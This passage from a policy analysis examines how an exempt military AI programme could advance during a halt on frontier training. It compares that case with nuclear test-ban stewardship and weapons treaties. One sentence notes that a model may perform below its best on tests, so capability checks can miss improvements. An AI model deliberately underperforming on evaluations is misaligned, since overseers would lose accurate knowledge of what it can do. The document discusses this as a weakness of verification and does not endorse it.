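The figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes from a standard rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per active parameter per token (a word or part of a word). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, so pre-training took about 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations. The developers judge that the model's reasoning trails the frontier by three to six months. If they are right, a programme with good methods could get close to the frontier with about a fiftieth of the computing used to train Grok 4.

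Leading companies rarely disclose how much computing their newest models took, so some have probably used more than Grok 4. Epoch finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A year of growth at that rate from Grok 4, released in July 2025, would bring the largest runs to about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. The 100,000-chip cluster would need two years for a run of that size.

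Before the final run, developers also use computing power to test ideas in smaller runs, generate training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of research computing spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. At those shares, a year on the 100,000-chip cluster would support a final run of about 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs.

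A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is large for a government but small for a leading AI company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about that many at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. The smallest of the five leading developers, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), used about 615,000. But OpenAI used roughly half its 2025 computing to serve customers, whereas a military programme with few users could use nearly all of its computing for research and training.

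### Better algorithms

In 2024 Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold from a 2024 study.

A newer estimate is higher and much less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single capability scale and related capability to training computing:

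C = k log F + b

Here C is capability, F is training FLOP, k measures how much extra computing raises capability, and b measures the quality of the training methods. Models in the same family are trained by the same methods and so share the same b, which means k can be estimated from the differences in their capability. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297/0.168)).

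The full range of estimates is from no saving to a fiftyfold saving in compute a year, mainly because k is estimated from only three model families. The Llama 3.1 family alone implies a twentyfold saving. Ho and colleagues distrust that figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. Over a three-year halt, a threefold yearly saving would make each operation 27 times as productive, and a sixfold saving 216 times.

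Those gains may depend on access to large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a published estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with small-scale experiments. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period might be only about twentyfold. The move from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, the design behind today's language models, accounted for 72% of the measured gain at 2023 scales, in logarithmic terms.

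An exempt programme could test new ideas at full size, while laboratories under the halt could test them only in small runs, where some of the best might look unremarkable. This would give the exempt programme an advantage beyond its bigger models. But if most progress comes from a few large steps, as this research suggests, the programme could also go years without finding one.

### Post-training and inference

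Post-training can also replace a lot of pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that training models to reason step by step cuts the pre-training needed for the same performance about tenfold, though the estimate is rough and varies between benchmarks. This reduction helps explain why GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks even though OpenAI probably used less compute to train it.

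A ministry that already held the weights of a leading model could skip pre-training and use its whole compute allowance for reinforcement learning. It would still need difficult tasks with reliable ways to mark the answers, and these take time to design. In cyber operations, a ministry might have better tasks than most companies.

A programme can also get better answers by giving a model more computing each time it runs. DeepSeek's smaller V4 model, V4-Flash, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train by the same rule of thumb, or 17 hours on the 100,000-chip cluster. When allowed to reason for longer, it did about as well as the Pro version on reasoning tasks, according to its developers, but still trailed on knowledge tests and the hardest agentic tasks. Training FLOP does not include the extra computing used for this reasoning.

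A programme can also use inference to generate training data. Epoch notes that a large model might generate data for a smaller one. It says it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should then include the computing used to train the larger one. An exempt programme could exploit this ambiguity by reporting only a small final training run after using far more computing to produce the data.

### AI systems that help with research

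The best public evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance.

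The estimate is fragile. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. According to METR, Anthropic also redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning.

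ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. By his account, METR found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that earlier in the year the company found that human review of code had become a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of it.

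Other evidence suggests that the effect could grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. That measures use rather than results. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly double the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, with the increase plausibly caused by AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already met the threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

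In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's result as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

Under a halt, civil laboratories would be left with the AI research assistants they had when it began. An exempt programme could train a better assistant, use it to design the next model, and repeat the process. If Lifland and colleagues are right about how close such systems are, this is the main way a small programme could get far ahead.

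### What would slow an isolated military programme

The evidence on the pace of progress comes from studies of companies that recruit internationally, read each other's papers and serve large numbers of customers. None of it comes from a classified government programme, which would lose some of these advantages.

Security clearance rules would keep many researchers with frontier experience out of an exempt programme. AI assistants could write much of the code, but if METR is right that they can't yet make the most important contributions, a shortage of senior researchers would still slow the programme. Small secret teams can still make major discoveries, though. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had worked out the essentials of public-key cryptography by 1974, before academics published the idea in 1976.

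Denain and Wu write that companies behind the frontier catch up cheaply by reading publications, hearing rumours, training on the outputs of leading models, studying how those models behave, or simply learning that something is possible. An exempt programme could use everything published before the halt. After that, restrictions on civil research would leave it with less new work to copy, so it would have to pay for more of its own experiments. Its secrecy rules would also keep outside experts from finding its mistakes.

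Companies learn from users where a model fails and which answers people prefer. A military programme would have fewer users to learn from. OpenAI serves around a billion people, while the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform is for three million staff. User data matters less for coding, mathematics and hacking, where a computer can check many results automatically. An isolated programme might therefore fall behind on general usefulness but keep up in the areas that most worry supporters of a halt.

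Governments usually buy computers slowly, and approving a site for secret work takes even longer. But a halt would make it easier for an exempt programme to get chips, because other developers would need fewer of them. The five leading developers used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates, so 100,000 would be less than 2% of their capacity. Those five probably used under half of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch. A ministry could rent machines that the halt had left idle, unless the halt forbade the transfer.

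### Low, middle and high cases

The author calculated the cases below to show how far an exempt programme would advance in two years under different assumptions. In each case, the programme trains one large model from scratch at the end of the two years.

The low case is a small government cluster with an inexperienced team. The middle case uses 100,000 chips and assumes that the slowdown from isolation roughly cancels the speedup from AI assistance. This leaves the older estimate, in which the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. In the high case, a leading company moves most of its cluster and staff into defence work, and AI makes algorithmic progress 1.7 times as fast. The yearly reduction is then 3^1.7, or about 6.5-fold.

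| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 20,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Utilisation | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Share of computing for the final run | 10% | 15% | 23% |
| Yearly saving from better methods | 1.5× | 3× | 6.5× |
| Final run, actual FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.9 × 10²⁷ |
| FLOP needed for the same result with methods from the start of the halt | 6 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 × 10²⁹ |
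| Position relative to a run of Grok 4's size at the start | 8 months behind | 6 months ahead | 20 months ahead |

The last row converts computing into time with the formula from Ho and colleagues, who found that frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year. The middle case uses about five times Grok 4's computing, which adds 0.168 × ln 5, or about 0.27 units. That is about half a year of ordinary progress. If the real frontier at the start of the halt was a run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, each case would be about six months worse, putting the low case 14 months behind that frontier, the middle case level with it and the high case 14 months ahead.

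The 1.7 comes from one company's overall progress on well-defined tasks, and applying it to algorithms alone is a guess. The savings are also slightly overstated, because a team must settle its methods before the final run begins. On the other hand, the cases leave out starting from an existing model. A programme in the low case would do better to post-train the best model it could get than to train a worse one from scratch.

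Between the low and high cases, the number of chips grows 25-fold and the two-year gain from methods grows about 19-fold, so a legal ceiling on military computing would limit only part of the difference. In the high case, the programme makes 20 months of progress at the industry's normal pace in two years, so the halt would slow it only a little. That case depends mostly on a company bringing its cluster and researchers into the exempt programme, so the rules for contractors may matter more than the rules for ministries.

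### How the results could reach civil laboratories

An exempt programme's advances could pass back to companies through staff, methods or weights. Each route needs different controls, none of which is likely to work perfectly.

While the halt lasts, knowledge from exempt work is most likely to reach commercial developers through staff. An engineer who works on both an exempt model and a commercial product can't forget what worked. Secrecy law can punish disclosure, but a hint may be enough, because a competitor who knows that an approach succeeds doesn't have to test the alternatives. A ministry could reduce the risk by assigning people to exempt work full time and barring them from civil model development for a period afterwards, though these terms would make recruitment harder.

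Leaked methods would help even a company that obeys the halt. If the methods behind three years of threefold annual savings in compute leaked, a lawful run of 10²⁴ FLOP would perform like a run of 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP using the methods known when the halt began, which is more than GPT-4 took. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly because publishing the details would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Companies evidently think a written description of their methods would help competitors.

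Military methods have spread through contractors before. Westinghouse built the reactor for the first nuclear submarine, USS *Nautilus*, and then used the same basic pressurised-water design at Shippingport, an early American civil nuclear power station. Most of the world's power reactors are now of this type. But secrecy can also last. GCHQ did not reveal its work on public-key cryptography until 1997, long after academics had discovered it independently.

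Anyone who stole an exempt model's weights would get the programme's whole result at once, without needing to understand how the model was trained. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, takes up about 1.6 terabytes at one byte per parameter, so it fits on a portable drive. Even if the weights stay secure, a model's capabilities can leak if many people can query it. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, a practice called distillation. An exempt model that thousands of contractors used for office work would face the same risk.

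The exempt programme's advances could reach commercial AI suddenly when the halt ends. In the middle case, two years of research make each operation nine times as productive. A company that could manage a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations before the halt could then use the same chips to match a pre-halt run of 4.5 × 10²⁷. The contractor would gain a large lead if it alone had the methods. Publishing them would let every laboratory advance at once, perhaps before anyone had solved the safety problems that justified the halt. Negotiators would need to decide in advance who may use the methods and when, because the contractor's engineers will already know them by the time the halt ends.

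## Nuclear stockpile stewardship as a model for permitted work

A defence ministry that can't get permission for new training may ask instead to keep its existing models working and its specialists employed. The United States has run its nuclear weapons programme on similar terms since 1992, when it stopped test explosions. Its laboratories maintain the warheads with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, which American officials call stockpile stewardship. The ban has held for more than three decades, but the laboratories now have far better tools than in 1992 and the weapons have become more capable. A halt on frontier training would have to prevent this kind of improvement.

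### How the United States stopped testing

The last American nuclear test, Divider, took place under the Nevada desert on 23 September 1992. It was the country's 1,054th, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2022), which runs the weapons programme inside the Energy Department. Nobody had planned it as the last. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Divider, 30 years later* describes it as the test that happened to come before a short moratorium.

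Congress imposed that moratorium against the president's wishes. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had announced a year-long pause in October 1991, and Russia continued it, so American supporters of a halt could argue that they were matching a rival. In August 1992, 17 Republicans joined 51 Democrats in the Senate to pass a nine-month halt despite a veto threat, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*. Frank von Hippel, a physicist who took part in the debate that followed, writes in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019) that President George H. W. Bush signed it "very reluctantly" that October.

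The law included an exemption for the weapons programme. After the nine months, the laboratories could carry out up to 15 more tests before a complete stop on 30 September 1996. The sponsors' original text, in the Congressional Record, set these limits:

- The laboratories could conduct no more than five tests in each reporting period, which was roughly a year.
- They could test only warheads that had received one of three named safety features, such as an explosive that is very hard to set off by accident.
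- They could also run one reliability test per period, if the president certified that it was vital to national security and Congress did not object within 60 days.
- Britain, which had no test site of its own, could use one of the permitted tests in each period.

The laboratories never used the exemption. In early 1993 every national-security agency wanted to carry out all 15 tests the law allowed, according to *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021). The laboratories asked the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, to approve them. To her staff's astonishment, she said she needed to learn more first, and invited outside experts to a meeting with the laboratory directors.

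Von Hippel and Ray Kidder, a retired weapons scientist, argued at the meeting that the technical case for the tests was weak. The only new safety feature proposed was a safer explosive for submarine missiles, which the Navy had already refused because it could make the warheads bigger and heavier. The laboratories did not appear to have specific doubts about any weapon's reliability. They wanted to use some of the tests to fill gaps in basic physics or to study bombs that other countries might build, but the law did not allow testing for either purpose.

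O'Leary decided against the tests. The defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed with her, but President Clinton took her side and extended the moratorium on 3 July 1993. He conceded that more tests could improve safety and reliability somewhat, but thought they would lead other countries to resume testing.

This exemption worked well because its purposes were narrow enough for an outsider to check and someone had to approve the tests in advance. Its success also depended on luck, since a different energy secretary might have signed the list the day it arrived.

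### The bargain behind the test-ban treaty

Von Hippel recalls Al Narath, the director of Sandia, telling O'Leary in effect that the laboratory directors could accept an end to testing if they received as much money for not testing. This is one participant's memory 26 years later, and he opposed the tests, but the budget is consistent with his account. The White House enforced a minimum of $3.6 billion a year for the weapons programme and gave the laboratories great freedom in spending it. Each director specified the investments he considered essential to his support for a test ban.

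Clinton announced the rest of the bargain in August 1995. The United States would seek a treaty banning every nuclear explosion, however small, and would protect its own arsenal with six "safeguards". The Joint Chiefs had first proposed safeguards of this kind in 1963 to win over sceptics of an earlier treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards*. The six are set out in the White House's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards* (1997):

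- a stewardship programme with a broad range of experiments
- modern laboratories that attract and keep scientists
- the ability to resume testing if the country leaves the treaty
- research on better ways to detect foreign tests
- intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes
- readiness to withdraw if the government loses confidence in a critical type of warhead

The second safeguard refers to research on which "continued progress in nuclear technology depends", so the bargain openly allowed for some advance beyond upkeep from the start.

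The last safeguard works together with an annual certification that Clinton introduced at the same time. Each year the laboratory directors and the commander of US nuclear forces advise on whether the warheads are still safe and reliable without testing. In *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*, Clinton (1995) promised that the president would be prepared to leave the treaty and test if the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify a critical warhead type. This gives the directors considerable influence over whether the ban continues, and gives the government a strong reason to keep funding their laboratories.

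The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature in September 1996, and the United States signed on the first day. In 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty, with less than a simple majority in favor. The directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories had told senators that stewardship was promising but that they couldn't guarantee its success. Opponents also doubted that anyone could verify compliance.

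The domestic ban has probably lapsed as well. The U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons* forbids underground tests after September 1996 "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test", at which point the prohibition lifts. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and nothing in the clause restores the ban. The sponsors' original text had no exception for foreign tests. The Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament* notes that the Clinton administration kept observing the moratorium anyway. A halt on AI training with a similar trigger could end for everyone because of one programme in a country that never joined.

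### The moratorium of 1958–61

The safeguards on staff and readiness reflect the failure of an earlier testing moratorium. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, without a treaty or inspections. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. On 1 September 1961, two days after announcing that it would resume testing, the Soviet Union began a series of more than 50 tests in about two months. One had a yield of around 50 megatons and remains the largest human-made explosion.

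A series of that size takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists must have been getting ready during the moratorium. The United States carried out a small underground test within two weeks but did not begin a major atmospheric series until April 1962. President Kennedy concluded that a free society could not keep its best scientists preparing for an experiment that might never happen.

The episode is good evidence for letting a state stay ready to resume, but it also shows the danger of doing so, because Soviet readiness made breaking the moratorium very rewarding. No rule required either side to declare its preparations. If a halt on AI training permits readiness, it should specify which preparations are allowed and let the other parties see them.

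Resuming AI training would take less preparation than resuming nuclear testing. The Energy Department has estimated that preparing a fully instrumented nuclear test would take two to three years, and a simple one at least several months. A ministry that normally runs existing models on a large cluster of chips could switch the cluster to training within days, provided it had kept a team that could manage a large training run.

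### What stewardship produced

The laboratories replaced test explosions with computer simulations, which they checked against records of past tests and against new experiments. The simulations predict how a warhead's plutonium core collapses and how the nuclear reactions then develop. In the early 1990s no computer could do this in enough detail, so the Energy Department paid for a succession of faster ones. The speeds below are in 64-bit operations per second on a standard benchmark.

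| Year | Machine | Laboratory | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | ASCI Red | Sandia | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 2008 | Roadrunner | Los Alamos | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2018 | Sierra | Lawrence Livermore | 9.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2024 | El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |

Computing speed therefore grew about 1.6 million times in 27 years, doubling roughly every 16 months.

The laboratories also run subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives compress plutonium that can't sustain a chain reaction. They held the first in July 1997 and had held 28 by August 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2015). By May 2024 the total had reached 34. The United States says the experiments comply with the treaty because no self-sustaining chain reaction takes place.

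The most expensive of the new projects was the National Ignition Facility at Livermore, which cost about $3.5 billion. It fires 192 lasers at a tiny pellet of hydrogen fuel to make it fuse, as in a thermonuclear weapon. When von Hippel wrote in 2019, it had not met its goal of producing more energy than the lasers delivered, and he described it mainly as a lifeline for a laboratory that some officials considered redundant. The facility met that goal on 5 December 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser energy produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The United States does not count these tiny bursts as nuclear explosions.

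The programme has done well by its own measure, since the annual reviews have kept finding the arsenal safe and reliable without explosive tests. In 2006 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, found that the plutonium cores of most warhead types should last at least a century, much longer than earlier estimates. In 2015 the energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, said that the laboratory directors believed they understood nuclear weapons better than they had in the era of testing.

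Stewardship has been expensive. The government requested about $8.8 billion for nuclear weapons work for 2016, and the budget had reached about $19 billion by 2024. Prices roughly doubled between 1995 and 2024, so the 2024 budget was more than twice the original minimum in real terms. Von Hippel points out that spending passed Cold War levels even though the number of operational weapons fell by about 80%. He doesn't attribute all of the increase to stewardship, and suspects that poor management and the profit-seeking companies that run the laboratories contributed. Still, a programme that began as compensation for a ban became large and permanent, and AI laboratories given a similar promise might also keep growing.

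### Maintenance or continued development?

Stewardship has been both, because the ban covers explosions and leaves the rest of a weapon alone. In a life-extension programme, engineers replace or refurbish a warhead's ageing parts so that it can serve for another two or three decades. They can improve it at the same time:

- The B61-11, which entered service in 1997, put an existing bomb in a hardened case so that it could penetrate the ground.
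- The refurbished W76 submarine warhead, which the government finished producing in 2018, has a new fuze. Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Theodore Postol estimated in 2017 that it roughly tripled American submarine missiles' ability to destroy hardened targets.
- The W76-2, in service by early 2020, is a low-yield version of the same warhead.
- The B61-12 bomb has a tail kit that steers it. Production ended in late 2024, and a higher-yield version, the B61-13, followed in 2025.

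None of these weapons needed a nuclear test, because each reused a nuclear design that the laboratories had already tested. The government is also developing the W93, a new submarine warhead, and intends to certify it without nuclear testing.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued in 1997 that stewardship was an "end run" around the test ban treaty that would let the laboratories keep designing weapons. India had refused to sign in 1996 partly because the treaty let the nuclear powers keep improving their arsenals without test explosions. Critics on the other side, including many Republican senators, worried that simulation would not be an adequate substitute for testing and that rivals would cheat.

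The ban slowed the design of new nuclear explosives. At the 1993 meeting, the laboratories wanted tests partly to develop a "reliable replacement warhead" with more margin for error. They argued that American warheads were so finely tuned that nobody could keep them working without tests. They pursued the replacement until 2008. By then, von Hippel writes, most of the American nuclear weapons establishment had concluded that the existing designs were good enough. Engineers had also found a cheaper way to increase the margin, by adding more of the gas that boosts the explosion. If a ministry claims that it can't keep its AI models working through a halt without a new training run, negotiators should remember that the weapons laboratories made a similar claim and were wrong.

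A frozen AI model could improve in much the same way as the B61. Its weights would stay the same, but better search tools, more computing for each answer or direct access to military sensors could let it do things it couldn't do when the halt began. Negotiators who accept the use of existing models will have to accept some progress of this kind.

### What counts as zero

The treaty bans any nuclear explosion but does not define one. The United States interprets the ban as "zero yield", meaning a test may not create a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) says the other nuclear-armed signatories seem to have settled on a similar reading.

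The line between permitted experiments and nuclear tests has moved over time. During the 1958–61 moratorium, Los Alamos secretly carried out about 35 "hydronuclear" experiments to check that weapons would not go off by accident. Some released a very small amount of nuclear energy, but American officials did not regard them as tests. An amendment in the Congressional Record shows that the Senate was still debating funding for such experiments in 1995. The zero-yield standard, however, ruled out any that went supercritical. Experiments can also cross the line by mistake. Chalmers and Wingo cite declassified US intelligence that a Chinese hydronuclear experiment went out of control in 1993.

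Monitors can't reliably detect explosions with yields close to zero. To be 90% confident of evading the treaty's seismic network, a state would have to keep the yield below the equivalent of about 100 tons of conventional explosive, compared with about 15,000 tons for the Hiroshima bomb. Chalmers and Wingo think that very small tests could help a state confirm an old design, but that it would probably need larger ones to develop a significantly better warhead. The treaty tolerates some uncertainty near zero because cheating there brings limited benefits.

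Even so, the uncertainty has caused a long dispute. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard, which Russia denied. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms-control official, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons (Liang, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, 2026). He said China had hidden the test by "decoupling", which usually means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. His colleague Christopher Yeaw later called it a "yield-producing" test but declined to say how big it was (OPB, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

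The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. A monitoring station in Kazakhstan recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart that day, but the test-ban organisation said the data allowed no firm conclusion, according to NTD's *US Releases New Details on Alleged 2020 Chinese Nuclear Test*. No other government had confirmed the allegation by mid-February, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026). China's disarmament ambassador did not answer the charge directly but accused the United States of hype, GMA Network reported. The treaty's technical staff are not allowed to state conclusions about compliance, according to the commentary on *Article IV*. On-site inspections can't begin until the treaty enters into force.

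### American statements on renewed testing

In late October 2025 President Trump said he had directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant, and some listeners thought he was referring to missiles. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Energy Department tests warheads, and routinely does so without nuclear explosions. A few days after Trump's statement, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

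Experts who spoke to Losey (*Experts*, 2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full nuclear tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. The United States has carried out more tests than any other country, while China has carried out only about 45, so a permanent stop preserves the American lead in test data.

The allegation against China gave a clearer meaning to Trump's phrase "an equal basis". In February 2026 Yeaw said that the United States would not remain at an "intolerable disadvantage", according to NewKerala's *US accuses China of yield-producing nuclear test, warns of 'intolerable disadvantage'* (2026). If China is secretly conducting very small tests, "an equal basis" could mean that the United States does too, which makes an accusation that nobody can check a reason to relax the rule.

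There was no public sign of an American nuclear explosion by early December 2026, and some steps that autumn pointed towards better monitoring. On 30 September NNSA set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of low-yield tests (NNSA, 2026). *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that in early October the administration was pressing for American and Chinese officials to visit each other's nuclear sites. At their November summit in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms-control talks, according to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (The Korea Times, 2026).

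### Where the comparison with AI fails

Seismic stations in other countries can record a nuclear explosion, but a training run produces no such signal. Satellites may spot a large data centre by its cooling equipment and power supply, but 100,000 H100s draw roughly 140 megawatts whether they are training a new model or running an old one. Undetected violations are also much more dangerous in AI. A hidden nuclear test with a yield of a few tons reveals a little about an old bomb, while a hidden training run could produce a model more capable than any other.

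Computing power would be a poor way to compensate AI laboratories for a halt. The weapons laboratories accepted the test ban partly in exchange for supercomputers, which can't set off a nuclear explosion. But El Capitan, the latest of these machines, could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, in about 16 hours at 40% utilisation. A government that needs its AI laboratories' support should offer salaries, evaluation work and hardware that can only run existing models.

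Warheads also age. Plutonium decays, explosives and plastics deteriorate, and half of the tritium gas in a warhead is gone in about 12 years. A correct copy of a model's weights will be identical in 50 years, but the chips that run the model wear out, its knowledge goes out of date, and attackers discover new ways to trick it. Models therefore need some upkeep, though less than warheads do, and engineers can do most of it without training any model.

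The two bans also stop different things. A nuclear test checks an existing weapon, so a state can keep making warheads under the CTBT as long as it trusts the design. Training is how developers make a model, so if the permitted work includes training on a reduced scale, developers can still make models on that scale.

The biggest difference is that permitted AI research may produce the forbidden capability. A simulated explosion releases no energy, and a subcritical experiment can't be scaled up into a bomb without breaking the ban. In AI, a small experiment can yield a method that lets a later permitted training run match the capability of a prohibited one. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer reported about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for its larger model. The MIRI draft begins to require approval at 10²² FLOP, more than 400 times as much. A stewardship programme that could run any experiment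 below that level could have invented the transformer without telling anyone.

### Sorting AI work into upkeep and advance

Upkeep means keeping an existing model usable and secure at roughly the ability it had when the halt began. Work counts as an advance if it produces a more capable model or a method that makes one cheaper to train. The classification below is the author's own.

| Work | Class | Reason |
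|---|---|---|
| Running frozen models | Upkeep | The weights stay the same. It becomes advance if the model's output helps to train or design a successor. |
| Safety evaluation | Upkeep | It measures what a model can already do. |
| Security fixes | Upkeep | Most of them change access controls and the software around the model. |
| Small experiments | Usually advance | They are how developers find better training methods. |
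| Fine-tuning | Depends on the result | Updating a model's vocabulary restores its usefulness, but reinforcement learning on hard tasks can add new abilities. |
| New training | Advance | It produces a new model and gives the team experience for the next one. |

Safety evaluations need safeguards because developers could use them to train dangerous abilities. To test whether a model can break into a computer network, for example, evaluators build realistic networks and a program that scores each attempt. The same networks and scores could be used in reinforcement learning to train a model to hack. Evaluators should therefore keep their tasks away from anyone who trains models. When they need to fine-tune a copy of a model to bring out hidden abilities, they should delete the copy afterwards.

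Research on making models safer is harder to classify because it can also make them more capable. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them working on AI safety, showed how to train a system from human judgements about its behaviour. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a model that only continued text into ChatGPT. Few people would want a halt to forbid safety research, since the halt is partly meant to give that research time to catch up. But a secret military programme is a bad place for it. A government could instead run safety experiments that train models in a civilian laboratory that shares its plans and results with the halt's inspectors, who could stop work that began to produce more capable models.

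For fine-tuning, drafters could limit the computing used and require tests of the result. The ministry would run the same tests before and after the work, and could use the new version only if it had not improved significantly in areas the halt is meant to control, such as cyberattack, biology and AI research. This would let an air force teach a model the names of new aircraft parts. Tests miss some abilities, and a model may perform below its best, so a low limit on computing would reduce the damage if the tests missed an improvement.

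A ministry may eventually ask to train a replacement for its old model, arguing that the old one is insecure and that the new one would be no more capable, only easier to protect. The weapons laboratories made a similar case for their Reliable Replacement Warhead. The request would be riskier with AI, because the team would use the best methods available and could easily produce a more capable model than it had promised. A replacement should therefore count as new training. The ministry could instead restrict access to the old model or switch to another existing one.

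Annual certification would also need changes. The directors judge whether a warhead would still meet a fixed specification. A defence ministry would be tempted to judge its AI model against whatever it feared a rival might have, and could then declare the model inadequate every year. Any certification should therefore compare the model only with its own performance on the day the halt began. People outside the ministry should carry out the tests, because the ministry would otherwise be certifying its own need for a new model.

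## What other weapons treaties permit and how those permissions were used

A nuclear test ban permits everything short of an explosion. Other weapons agreements describe the military work they permit, and negotiators of a halt could borrow their wording. The permission in the Chemical Weapons Convention has worked best, probably because it limits quantities and sites and provides for inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention permits work according to its purpose and has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union used this as cover for a very large weapons programme. No state has yet used the provision that lets states remove submarine fuel from nuclear inspection. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not restrict research, and American officials later argued about what counted as research.

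### Biological agents for protection

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Article I, as reprinted by the National Academies, bans biological agents and toxins unless their type and quantity are justified for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". (Prophylactic work prevents disease, for example with vaccines.) The ICRC (Red Cross) overview *The Biological Weapons Convention* notes that the ban is not absolute. An army may, for example, grow anthrax to test a vaccine or a detector. The convention sets no maximum amount, so in practice each state decides how much its research needs. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

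The Soviet Union expanded its germ-weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and other medical products. Its institutes worked on antibiotic-resistant plague bacteria, and its plants could have produced anthrax by the tonne in wartime.

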